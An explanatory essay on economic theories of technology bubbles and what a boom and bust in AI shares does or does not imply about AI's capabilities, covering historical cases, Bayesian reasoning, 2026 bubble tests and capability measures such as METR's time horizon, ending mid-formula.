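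If Miller is right, overpricing should be easier to sustain among private AI start-ups, which are almost impossible to sell short, than at a company such as Nvidia, whose shares are easy to borrow. The same should be true of start-ups in any other field that divides opinion.

This kind of bubble can form without a technology. Between 2005 and 2008, investors in China traded warrants that gave them the right to sell certain shares at a fixed price. Share prices had risen so far that most of these warrants were almost certain to expire worthless, and anyone could work this out from public prices. But short selling was illegal, and while the warrants were practically worthless, each changed hands more than three times a day on average.

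### Perez's sequence

Carlota Perez, who studies the history of technology, thinks that crashes are a normal stage in how economies absorb major technologies. As Burnett explains in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, Perez divides the period since the Industrial Revolution into five surges of 50 to 60 years, each based on a cluster of related inventions.

A surge begins with an installation period, in which financiers pour money into the new industries and speculation ends in a crash. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and most people begin to benefit. Perez thinks the crash helps cause this shift. In a passage from her 2002 book, quoted by Stratechery, she describes a recession that brings "financial capital back to reality" and creates pressure for new regulation and institutions. A "golden age" can follow, but only if a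 society makes the right choices.

Perez dates each surge from a single event. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* lists the last four crashes in the table, and the canal panic of the 1790s completes the series:

| Surge | Starting event | Crash | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | Canal panic, 1793 | 22 |
| Steam and railways | Trial of the Rocket locomotive, 1829 | Railway panic, 1847 | 18 |
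| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steelworks, 1875 | Panic of 1893 | 18 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | Wall Street crash, 1929 | 21 |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Internet crash, 2000 | 29 |

Perez fitted the regular intervals after the fact, choosing the starting events when she already knew which technologies had succeeded and when markets had crashed. She also had many crashes to choose from. *Kindleberger Cycles* (Morck, 2021), a paper on four centuries of manias, lists others in 1825, 1836, 1857, 1873, 1903 and 1907. With so many crashes, it is easy to find one about 20 years after almost any important invention.

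A better test is what has happened since Perez published her book in 2002. Her theory implies that the crash of 2000 should have led to a golden age. Two decades later it had not arrived, and in a 2022 piece included in her list of *Articles and Blogs*, she explained why the installation period of the information surge had lasted so long. She gives six reasons, the main ones being China and a global financial system detached from production. These may be good reasons, but a theory that allows for a 20-year delay is hard to refute.

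According to Wladawsky-Berger (2024), Perez wrote in March 2024 that AI is best understood as part of the information revolution that began with the microprocessor, so it does not have its own surge in her scheme. The internet boom of the 1990s was a big leap within that revolution, and AI may be another. If so, the crash expected in the middle of the surge already happened in 2000, and it is unclear from her original sequence whether another should follow.

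The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) reports her view that the world has reached a new turning point. She attributes it to dysfunctional financial markets, concentrated corporate power, populism and climate change. She thinks a golden age depends on politics. Earlier societies set up antitrust agencies to restrain powerful companies and welfare states to protect workers whose jobs disappeared.

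### What the theories imply about the technology

The three explanations disagree about whether prices are ever too high, and about what a boom and bust implies:

| Explanation | Why prices fall | Were prices above fundamental value? | What a boom and bust implies about the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and risk | Adoption makes the risk economy-wide | No | It may be about to spread everywhere |
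| Disagreement | More shares come to market, or short selling gets easier | Yes | Investors disagree about it |
| Perez's sequence | Speculation has run ahead of practical use | Yes | Little, because the scheme covers only successes |

So none of these theories supports the conclusion that a technology will fail because there is a bubble around it. It would be just as wrong to treat a crash as proof of success. Pástor and Veronesi explain why a technology that the economy adopts tends to produce a boom and bust, but a boom and bust can have other causes. In their model, shares would also rise and fall if a technology looked promising for several years and then disappointed. They would fall for a different reason, because investors would be lowering their estimates of the technology's productivity while adoption became less likely.

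Wang and Chen view AI as a real technological revolution with local bubbles, and note that this is consistent with Pástor and Veronesi's model. The model cannot show that the revolution is real, so Wang and Chen rely on separate evidence for that, such as companies' adoption of AI and its effects on productivity.

### Do bubbles pay for useful things?

Some economists go further and argue that bubbles make societies better off. Morck begins by noting that a company gets little of the benefit from an invention it pays for, the same gap that Nordhaus measured. By the estimates Morck cites, corporate research typically returns 10 to 15% a year to the company and 40 to 85% to society as a whole.

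A research project might return 8% a year to a company and 50% to society. If the company's investors require 12%, a sensible manager will turn the project down, and society will lose the benefit. During a mania, investors will fund it anyway. Morck thinks that companies persistently do too little research, and that manias partly make up for this. He thinks they do so better than patents or government subsidies, which lobbyists can manipulate for their own ends. He cites evidence that companies increase research spending more than other investment during bubbles, and that the inventions financed in the 1920s and 1990s were unusually important.

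Morck also lists what investors left behind when they lost their money, including canals, railways, power grids and the internet. France suppressed speculation in shares after a crash in 1720, and in 1852 it still had only 750 miles of telegraph wire. He suggests that countries prone to manias have therefore outgrown their rivals. This is the weakest part of his argument, because Britain and France differed in many other ways. The survival of a canal also doesn't show that a bubble was necessary, since investors might have built it later, when there was enough traffic to pay for it.

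William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, calls such episodes "productive bubbles". In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, DeLong quotes at length from Janeway's November 2025 essay on AI. Janeway argues that nobody can know in advance what a transformative technology will earn, so speculators have to pay for the years of trial and error before anyone finds profitable uses. The companies that build the infrastructure often go bankrupt, but others can still use what they built. He thinks language models may not become profitable, given the cost of running them and correcting their mistakes.

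DeLong accepts much of this but adds that booms also produce waste. Fraudsters thrive, and enthusiasts build things that nobody will ever need. Other projects lose money for their owners while benefiting everyone else, as when a fibre network helps every business in a city but earns only its subscription fees. Investors cannot tell from their losses which kind of project they funded. DeLong expects AI to benefit its users greatly, while competition keeps model suppliers' profits low.

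Few people have tried to compare the benefits of bubbles with the costs. Morck cites a model by Kevin Lansing in which a technology bubble benefits society if the social return on research is more than 2.5 times the private return. One estimate of that ratio is five, which would make such bubbles worthwhile. But another estimate in Morck's paper subtracts the social costs of innovation and comes to only two, in which case a bubble would do more harm than good.

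The harm can be severe. Morck cites studies finding that financial crises leave output 2 to 10% below its previous trend, and that governments spend an average of 5 to 13% of a year's output rescuing banks. People who never bought a share can lose their jobs. Even if a bubble raises a country's income in the long run, the people it harms may not be the ones who benefit.

The damage a crash does depends largely on whether shareholders bought with borrowed money. If they used their own savings, they become poorer but the economy can usually carry on. If they borrowed, their losses spread to the banks, which then stop lending to healthy businesses. Morck and Janeway therefore consider bubbles in shares less dangerous than bubbles in credit. American banks lent freely to share buyers in the 1920s, and the Great Depression followed the crash of 1929. Banks played little part in the internet bubble,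 and the recession of 2001 was short and mild. The comparison is only suggestive, because other causes contributed to the Depression. DeLong lists heavy debt and suppliers' loans to their own customers among the risks of the AI boom.

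## How often do bubbles form around technologies that fail?

A bubble is evidence that a technology will fail only if bubbles form more often around technologies that fail than around ones that work. Pástor and Veronesi's model gives no reason to expect this, because the technologies whose shares boom and bust in the model are the ones that succeed. Finding out whether it happens in practice requires counting how many technologies of each kind had bubbles.

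Statisticians compare the two frequencies with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is a bubble and the claim is that the technology will fail, so the ratio is

P(bubble | technology fails) / P(bubble | technology works)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. If 90% of failing technologies had bubbles and only 30% of working ones did, the ratio would be 3, and a bubble would be a serious warning. If both figures were 60%, the ratio would be 1, and a bubble would reveal nothing either way. Researchers have studied the bottom half of this fraction in some detail and the top half hardly at all.

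### Fifty-one innovations that succeeded

The best estimate of how often bubbles form around major innovations comes from *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018). The paper tested for bubbles in the share prices of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000, and found them in 73% of cases, or about 37 of the 51. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it at its launch, and when it could help other industries grow, as the smartphone did for apps (an example from the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity*, 2018).

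The companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and the larger the bubble, the more money they raised. On average, investors who bought when the bubble began and held until it ended still beat the market. This doesn't apply to investors who bought near the peak, but it suggests that the innovations added lasting value to the companies.

Alina Sorescu complained in the press release that earlier studies had relied on hindsight to identify bubbles. A statistical test applies the same rule to every company. The best-known one, called PSY after the economists Phillips, Shi and Yu, looks for explosive growth. Suppose a share's price is its fundamental value plus a bubble. The bubble part pays no income, so investors who know it is there will hold the share only if they expect that part to grow at the discount rate, and it therefore compounds. Ordinary share prices wander up and down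 without accelerating. To tell the two apart, the test estimates β in the equation

Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ = α + βPₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here Pₜ is the price in month t, usually divided by dividends or some other measure of the company's worth, α is a constant and εₜ is the effect of that month's news. In ordinary times β is close to zero, because the level of the price does little to predict its next move. If β is clearly positive, the price climbs faster the higher it gets. With a β of 0.03, and with α and εₜ at zero, it would rise by 3% a month, or 43% a year. Researchers repeat the estimate over many overlapping periods. They date the start of the bubble to the month when the evidence for a positive β passes a threshold, and the end to the month when it drops back below that threshold.

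A test of this kind can mistake a success for a bubble. When a new technology takes off, the profits investors can reasonably expect may grow explosively for a while, but dividends change too slowly to reflect this. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that PSY and similar tests report too many bubbles, using evidence from the internet boom and from AI. This error should be most common around technologies that work, so the true figure for overpriced successes may be lower than 73%. With only 51 cases, the result is also consistent with any rate from about 60% to 85%.

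The larger problem is that the study sampled "major" innovations, and people call an innovation "major" because it went on to matter. An earlier version, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), was stricter still and covered only 16 innovations classed as "epochal". Both versions therefore estimate how often bubbles form around successes. This selection bias doesn't affect the bottom half of the ratio, which is about successes, but we can't infer from the 73% whether bubbles form more or less often around failures.

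### Successes without a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch worry about a different selection bias, which they illustrate with racehorses. Suppose that most winners of the Triple Crown, three famous American races, ate more oats than vegetables. That wouldn't be a good reason to change a horse's diet, because the horses that came last may also have eaten more oats than vegetables. Books that cover only manias have the same problem.

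The researchers studied 58 major innovations made between 1850 and 1970, whether or not a bubble had followed. The list runs from vulcanised rubber to the hovercraft, according to Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019). No share-price database went back far enough, so they built some indices themselves and read old newspapers to learn what investors had believed.

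Radio had one of the clearest booms and busts. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American maker of radios, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Most of the market crashed too, but few shares lost 97% of their value. Yet the proportion of American homes with a radio rose from about 40% in the 1930 census to 83% in the 1940 census. Insulin, which saved the lives of diabetic children in the 1920s, set off no speculation, and neither did polyester or the laser.

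Goldfarb and Kirsch trace the difference to four factors. The first is uncertainty about who will profit from a technology and how. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from sets, transmitters or broadcasting, so every kind of radio company had a plausible story. There was little doubt about who would profit from the telephone, because the courts upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents. The second factor is the existence of pure plays, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology. Insulin had almost no pure plays, because Eli Lilly, its American manufacturer, sold many other drugs and was still a family company.

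The third factor is a story that leads many investors to the same conclusion, often after a dramatic public event. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, airlines and aircraft companies made 127 share offerings. The fourth factor is a supply of novice investors, who are especially drawn to products they can see and use. A radio broadcast of the Metropolitan Opera meant more to them than the Nipkow disk, an 1885 invention essential to early television.

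None of the four factors requires the technology to fail. The first may be more common among failures, since a technology with no obvious way to make money may never find one. The fourth is probably more common among technologies that work, at least well enough for the public to see them working. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the framework was not designed to measure this.

After settling on these factors, Goldfarb and Kirsch tested them on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, the personal computer and keyhole surgery. That was a fairer test than the original 58, because they could no longer adjust the theory to fit the cases. They claim only that the factors make a bubble more likely. In their chapter on missing bubbles, they discuss technologies that should have had a bubble according to their theory but did not.

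Counting bubbles also takes more judgement than a single percentage suggests. In mid-1879 the National Bell Telephone Company struggled to sell shares at $50. Then its strongest rival, Western Union, agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and within months Bell was selling shares for $600. Shares in its successor rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884, and then recovered to between $200 and $230. Goldfarb and Kirsch can't say whether the first rise or the later swings were a bubble. The first rise followed excellent news, and the only investors they can identify were rich.

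Goldfarb has less doubt that AI is in a bubble. In October 2025, Brian Merchant of Wired asked him to apply the framework to AI. Goldfarb found that it met all four conditions and gave it an eight on a scale from zero to eight. His score is an informed opinion about the market for AI shares, but none of the conditions measures whether AI models can do what their makers promise, and radio, which worked, would also have scored highly in 1928.

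Goldfarb had also warned of a bubble much earlier, in *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a February 2019 interview with Maryland Today. He said one was forming in machine learning and gave self-driving cars as his example. He mentioned that the head of Waymo, Google's sister company, doubted that such cars would ever work in all conditions, and he thought Tesla was overvalued. By the end of 2021 Tesla's shares had risen more than tenfold, and by 2025 Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. Many smaller self-driving companies did collapse in between, so he was partly right about the investments. But anyone who took the warning as a forecast about machine learning itself would have been wrong, because the field has achieved a great deal since then.

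### One lamp, two cities

Goldfarb and Kirsch's best example is electric lighting, which had a bubble in one country but not in another. On 29 April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit the main square of Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, which make light by sending a current across the gap between two carbon rods. People could see the lamps from miles away, newspapers marvelled at them, and electric lighting soon seemed inevitable. But nobody had yet invented an electricity meter, and it was unclear whether the profits would go to the companies that made the lamps or to those that sold the power.

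Cleveland had no bubble in electric lighting, even though the technology was uncertain and had an exciting story. The money came from the city's business elite, many of whom knew Brush or his friends. They bought shares to keep, and there was barely a market for selling them. Until the city opened a stock exchange in 1900, its newspapers quoted share prices for only two of the companies that had grown up around Brush. Perhaps forty dubious promoters also tried to raise money for electric lighting, apparently with little success.

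The Anglo-American Brush company brought the same lamps to London. It set up "little Brushes", local companies with the exclusive right to use the system in their area. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with permission to raise £9 million. In mid-May, Anglo-American's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days.

London's stock exchange made it much easier to gamble on such companies. It charged lower commissions than New York's and would list any share that people wanted to trade, however small the company. It also settled trades once a fortnight, rather than the next day as in New York, so a buyer could sell at a profit before having to pay.

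Both cities had the same lamps, so how well the lamps worked cannot explain the difference between the cities. The crash of 1882 was evidence about the London Stock Exchange rather than about electric light. Goldfarb and Kirsch warn against generalising from one example, and the cities differed in other ways, but the case shows that the same technology can produce a bubble in one place and not in another, depending on who can buy the shares.

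### Bubbles around technologies that disappointed

It is easy to find bubbles, or at least booms and busts, around technologies that let people down. One of them was in AI.

In the 1980s, AI mostly meant expert systems, programs that applied rules their makers had collected by interviewing specialists. XCON, one of the first to make money, checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which parts each customer's machine needed. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Other large companies wanted expert systems too, and many ran them on newly bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed around the programming language that most AI researchers used. Several young AI companies went public in 1983 and 1984, including Symbolics, the leading maker of Lisp machines.

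The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. One manufacturer went bankrupt that year, and its competitor Symbolics followed in 1993. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run the same programs for much less money, so progress in computing ruined the makers of Lisp machines. Expert systems had a deeper problem, because they failed when a case fell outside their rules and could not learn, so specialists had to keep rewriting thousands of rules by hand.

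Companies had oversold AI by 1988, but the best evidence of this was technical and was available before the crash. In 1984 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank publicly warned that business expectations had run far ahead of what the programs could do, and that an "AI winter" would follow. Anyone who concluded in 1988 that computers would never do a specialist's work would have been wrong, though it took decades and a different method to show this.

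Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, boomed around 2000. Carmakers hoped to replace petrol engines with them, and DaimlerChrysler promised to sell fuel-cell cars by 2004. Plug Power, an American fuel-cell company with very little revenue, went public in October 1999 at $15 a share. Within months the price passed $150, and by the end of 2002 it was below $10. Toyota did not start selling its first mass-produced fuel-cell car, the Mirai, until December 2014, and by then battery-powered cars were well ahead.

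Shares in 3D Systems, which makes 3D printers, rose about tenfold between the start of 2012 and January 2014, as enthusiasts predicted a printer in every home. Two years later the shares had lost more than 90% of their value, and the company had stopped making its home printer. Most families had no use for one, but manufacturers now print aircraft parts and the shells of most hearing aids.

The metaverse, a shared virtual world in which people were supposed to work and socialise, became famous when Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. MANA, a digital token that people used to buy land in a virtual world called Decentraland, rose from less than $1 to nearly $6 in the month after the announcement, and cost less than 50 cents by the end of 2022. MANA's price is better evidence of a metaverse bubble than Meta's share price, because nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising.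 Meta's shares fell by three quarters and were back above their old peak in early 2024. Its virtual reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024.

In most of these cases the technology could do its task. Fuel cells produced electricity, the printers printed and the headsets displayed virtual worlds. But they didn't provide enough benefit, or not enough customers would pay for it. Expert systems came closest to failing at their task, though even XCON did its job. Theranos is a clearer example of a technology that didn't work. Investors valued the blood-testing company at about $9 billion in 2014, although its device could not reliably perform most of the tests it offered. But Theranos was a single private company that had deceived its investors, and other laboratories could still test blood.

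It is also hard to tell whether a technology has failed or is only late. Fuel cells had failed if judged by DaimlerChrysler's deadline of 2004. But in October 2025 the investment firm Brookfield agreed to spend up to $5 billion installing fuel cells from another company, Bloom Energy, to power AI data centres. These differ in design and purpose from the ones in cars, so it's debatable whether the deal vindicates the enthusiasts of 2000. Any count of failures needs a deadline and a definition of the technology, and either can change the result. For example, "AI" counts as a failure of the 1980s if it means expert systems, but as a late arrival if it means machines that can do expert work.

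A technology that succeeds late can be as bad for investors as one that fails, but the difference matters much more to someone who wants to know whether progress will stop.

### Failures without a bubble

These cases cannot show how often bubbles form around technologies that fail, because we remember them for their soaring and crashing share prices. A fair count must also include technologies that failed without a bubble.

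Many technologies have failed without a bubble. In 1970 AT&T launched the Picturephone, a video telephone, in Pittsburgh. It was expensive, hardly anyone wanted one, and AT&T soon gave up. No bubble formed because AT&T was so large that buying its shares was not a bet on the Picturephone. (Video calls later became common, so this is another technology that succeeded late.) Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years but never led to a fleet of successors. Two governments had paid for its development, and private investors had little to speculate in because, as with insulin, no company was devoted mainly to that technology.

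Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample includes a few technologies that achieved less than people had hoped, such as the hovercraft and the Wankel engine, a petrol engine with a rotor in place of pistons. General Motors agreed to pay $50 million for the right to use the Wankel but never sold a car with one. A handful of cases among 58 is too few to estimate a rate, and Goldfarb and Kirsch picked the 58 for their importance too.

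The closest thing to a systematic comparison is a study of individual inventions, *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022), which examined more than a million patents. During bubbles, a new patent raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Yet measures of the patents' actual value, such as how often later patents cited them, did not change significantly, according to UCLA Anderson Review, so investors were paying more for inventions of about the usual quality.

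Haddad and colleagues attribute the overpayment to investors' disagreement over which company will win. Each investor overvalues the patents of the company they favour, much as in the big market delusion. Competitors' share prices barely move, although those patents will hurt their profits.

The result is only indirect evidence against the idea that bubbles form around bad technology. Citations show that other inventors found a patent useful, but they don't show whether customers did. Engineers can build on one another's work for years in a field that never finds a market, as fuel cell inventors often did.

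### From a bubble to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how far a bubble should change someone's mind. It says that the odds that a technology works, after the news of a bubble, are

new odds = old odds × P(bubble | technology works) / P(bubble | technology fails)

Suppose someone gives a technology a 50% chance of working and accepts that 73% of working technologies have bubbles. If 40% of failing technologies also have bubbles, seeing a bubble changes the odds that the technology works to 0.73/0.40, or 1.83 to 1, which is a 65% chance. The table gives the result for other rates and for someone who starts out 90% sure.

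| Failing technologies with bubbles | Likelihood ratio for failure | Chance it works, starting from 50% | Chance it works, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.55 | 65% | 94% |
| 73% | 1.00 | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 1.23 | 45% | 88% |
| 100% | 1.37 | 42% | 87% |

Nobody has measured the rate in the first column well, so we don't know which row is right. But the last row shows the largest possible effect. If every failing technology had a bubble, learning of one would lower the chance of success only from 50% to 42%, because bubbles are also so common around technologies that work. That drop is too small to justify being sure that AI will fail.

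The limit depends on the 73%, which may be too high. If a stricter test found bubbles around only 30% of successes and 90% of failures, the chance of success would fall from 50% to 25%. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann studied many countries' stock markets since the start of the twentieth century and found that after a market had doubled, the chance that it gave back its gains was only about 10%. A whole country's market is much steadier than the shares of a few young companies, so his figure can't replace the 73%. But it does show that a test requiring a doubling and a complete reversal will find far fewer bubbles than a test for explosive growth. The same definition has to be used for successes and failures.

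The rate for failures also depends on which failures are counted. AI has already attracted customers and enormous investment, so the relevant failures are technologies that had come about as far and then disappointed. Their rate could well be as high as the rate for successes. Counting every failed invention would bring the rate close to zero, because most fail in a laboratory or a small private company before the public has heard of them. A bubble would then be misleadingly strong evidence that AI works. At a rate of 5%, for instance, it would raise the probability from 50% to 94%.

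To measure how often bubbles form around technologies that fail, researchers would need a list of promising technologies made before the results were known. Every year since 1995, for example, the consultancy Gartner has published its view of which technologies are attracting the most excitement. Researchers could set a deadline, define success, and then apply the same test for bubbles to every technology on the early lists. They would also have to record which technologies had pure plays. Otherwise they might mistake a difference in what investors could buy, like the one between Cleveland and London, for a difference in what the technologies could do.

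## What do bubble tests and share price falls measure in the case of AI?

Nobody has yet made such a list, but several researchers have tested AI shares for a bubble. In the autumn of 2026, their estimates of the probability of a bubble ranged from about 40% to 97%. They used magazine articles, share prices and sales of new shares, and none of them tested an AI model. AI shares then fell steeply in October and November, so we can compare how prices and AI's abilities changed over the same weeks.

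### The language of The Economist

The highest estimate comes from economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge. In *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (25 November 2026), Grotteria and Othen put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% and advised business leaders to prepare for a crash.

The researchers measured how alarmed financial journalists sounded. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they used a language model to pick out about 468,000 articles that discussed financial markets in substance from some 796,000 in The Economist. They then used it to score each article on several features of a bubble, such as how strongly it conveyed a speculative story. The articles ran from 1843 to 2013, and the researchers extended the resulting index to September 2026. They studied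 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the Railway Mania, the internet boom and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026).

Three statistical models then turned the scores into probabilities. The 97% comes from a dynamic factor model, which assumes that one hidden cause, here speculation, makes many indicators rise and fall together. The model estimates how strong that cause is at each date. The other two gave about 40%, still far above the historical average. The results differ because each model weighs the scores differently.

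News accounts disagree about the index's past record. For the internet boom, *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), gives a reading of 92% at the peak in 2000, while Wilkins gives 94% for the period before the crash. Both could be right if they refer to different dates. The more important disagreement is about what a figure of 74% measures. *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that the index gave a correct signal in 74% of bubbles, but Techkoll describes the 74% as a share of comparisons. If each comparison tests whether the index scored a bubble period higher than an ordinary one, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 74% would be a useful but modest result.

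The researchers also found that journalists overstate the risk of a crash. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, about three and a half times the actual rate of 5.7%. A change in tone is more informative. According to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40 to 50%. If that threshold applies to all three models, the reading of 97% is far above it and the other two have only just reached it.

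This record may be less impressive than it sounds, because it rests on only a few crashes and anyone who already knows their dates can pick the threshold that fits them best. A language model trained on histories of the internet crash may also detect more alarm in an article from 1999 than readers did at the time. Researchers can reduce this problem by training the model only on text written before the crash.

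The index also mixes doubts about a technology with doubts about the price of its shares. An article warning that AI doesn't work would raise it, and so might one that praised AI but warned that the shares cost too much. 中财网 reports that the researchers consider AI enormously productive and think investors are still working out what it is worth, so they don't treat the result as a verdict on the technology. The Intellectualist (2026) points out in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* that none of the study's figures is the probability of an imminent crash, despite the "major market collapse" in the business school's headline.

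### Lamont's four signs

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management who used to teach finance at the University of Chicago, relies on judgement more than on a statistical model. He looks for four signs: shares that are expensive relative to their value, investors who think prices are too high but expect them to rise further, companies selling new shares, and new money coming into the market. In January 2026 he saw all of them except the sale of new shares, and said there was no bubble. *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by November he put the probability of a bubble at 70%.

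Lamont cares about new shares because he regards company executives as the "smart money". They know their businesses well, and when they sell new shares to the public, it may be because they think the price is too high. In the year to 12 November 2026, American companies sold $2.4 trillion more of their own shares than they bought back. In the previous year, they bought back $69 billion more than they sold.

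But $2.2 trillion of the total comes from SpaceX, which went public in June and which Lamont counts at its full market value. Without SpaceX, net sales were $192 billion. The seven large technology companies whose rise since 2022 prompted much of the worry about a bubble had net sales of $276 billion, so the remaining companies must have bought back about $84 billion more stock than they sold. Lamont puts net sales at 3.1% of the value of the stock market, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX, they would be about 0.25%.

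Lamont is also unsure why companies are selling shares. Executives may think their shares are overpriced, or they may need money to build data centres. Meta, for example, plans to raise nearly $98 billion by selling shares to fund its AI spending. Lamont told Lichtenberg that both explanations could be right. If companies mainly need money for data centres, they would sell shares even at a fair price, and they would sell the most when they expected strong demand for AI.

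Other parts of his case have little to do with AI. Long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, had risen by about one percentage point during the year, which lowers the fundamental value of all shares. Professional investors had also started to retreat from technology shares. In a Bank of America survey in November, fund managers who held more of them than usual outnumbered those who held fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 a month earlier, the largest monthly drop since 2006.

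Lamont named several events that would make him certain of a bubble, including a successful stock market listing by Anthropic and a wave of smaller listings, perhaps five a week. He called the market possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued".

### Prices that accelerate

Date-stamping tests use only share prices. Like the PSY test, they check whether a price climbs faster the higher it gets, and estimate when this behaviour began and ended. Sarkar and Wells (2026) applied a new date-stamping test to twelve large technology and chip companies in *Is There an AI Bubble?*.

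Sarkar and Wells were worried that changes in volatility could mislead older bubble tests. Those tests assume that a share's typical daily swings stay the same size, but AI shares are calm in some months and volatile in others, and a few large rises in a volatile month can look like explosive growth. One older test, PWY, found bubbles in 11 of the 12 companies for 2022 to 2026 and in 10 of the 11 it could examine for 2018 to 2020. Sarkar and Wells think it implausible that nearly every company was in a bubble in both periods. Their own test, which allows volatility to change, found bubble behaviour in six companies in the later period and only in Tesla in the earlier one.

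The threshold for the start of a bubble was set using simulations of ordinary share prices with changing volatility. Only one simulated series in ten exceeded it, so twelve companies without bubbles would produce about one false alarm. The test result had to stay above the threshold for two months, so that a brief jump would not count as the start of a bubble. A bubble ended when the result had stayed below a second threshold for a month.

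By these rules, Alphabet and the memory chip maker Micron entered bubbles in October 2025, a month after TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of many of the most advanced chips. All three bubbles were still going when the data ended in 2026. The test found no lasting bubble in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, or in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. It did find an earlier Nasdaq bubble, from April 1995 to September 2000.

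Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, though one of their charts marks January to August 2024. The bubble began just after Nvidia announced unexpectedly high profits, and they count this timing in favour of their method. But the timing also suggests that the shares rose because the company had become more valuable, and such tests can mistake that kind of rise for a bubble. They can also treat a bubble as having collapsed when the price has simply stopped accelerating. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after the bubble had supposedly collapsed.

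The test also detected no bubble in Nvidia or the Nasdaq in early 2026, yet both fell sharply that autumn. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value without an explosive rise just beforehand, as the company's market value had risen by only about a fifth between March and its peak in October.

### Inputs and results

Other tests also depend on prices. Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, compares prices with their long-run trend. By that standard he considers AI a bubble, yet GMO (2026) also describes AI as an innovation that may matter as much as the railways did. Atsiwo (2025), in *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news*, tries to forecast bubbles in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, from economic statistics and the tone of news articles. The method first uses a test for explosive prices to decide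 which past periods were bubbles, so it learns to predict that test's results, including any mistakes.

| Test | What goes into it | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| London Business School and Cambridge | The language of articles in The Economist | 97% by one model and about 40% by two others, September 2026 |
| Lamont | Valuations, investors' beliefs, sales of new shares, inflows of money | 70%, November 2026 |
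| Sarkar and Wells | Daily share prices | Continuing bubbles in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron, early 2026 |
| Grantham | Prices relative to their long-run trend | A bubble, January 2026 |
| Wang and Chen | Prices, profit forecasts, mood, share sales, capital spending | Bubbles in parts of the industry, May 2026 |

One of Wang and Chen's measures, residual exuberance, comes closest to taking the technology into account. It is defined as log P − log V, where P is the price and V is an estimate of fundamental value. It is zero when the two are equal and about 1.1 when the price is three times the value. To estimate V, an analyst has to forecast profits, and might assess what AI models can do as part of the forecast. But it would then be circular to use the result as evidence about AI's abilities, because the estimate of V already depends on the analyst's judgment of them.

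These five tests also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent tests would be. Most of them use share prices directly, and journalists write about bubbles partly because prices have risen. Even if the tests correctly identify a bubble, they are little help in predicting when prices will fall. klementoninvesting draws that lesson in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, based on a study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood of American shares that had boomed and bust since 1980.

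### Two ways to measure capability

If bubble tests don't measure what AI can do, assessing that requires other measurements. Two of these cover long enough periods to compare with share prices.

One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software, and success becomes rarer as they get longer, roughly according to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

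where t is the time a person needs, k sets how quickly success declines with length, and h is the model's time horizon. With a horizon of one hour and a k of 1, a model would succeed at 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These are human working times, and the model itself may finish an hour's work in a few minutes, or run for a day and fail.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch therefore estimates a difficulty D for each benchmark and a capability C for each model, so that a model's expected score is

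1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

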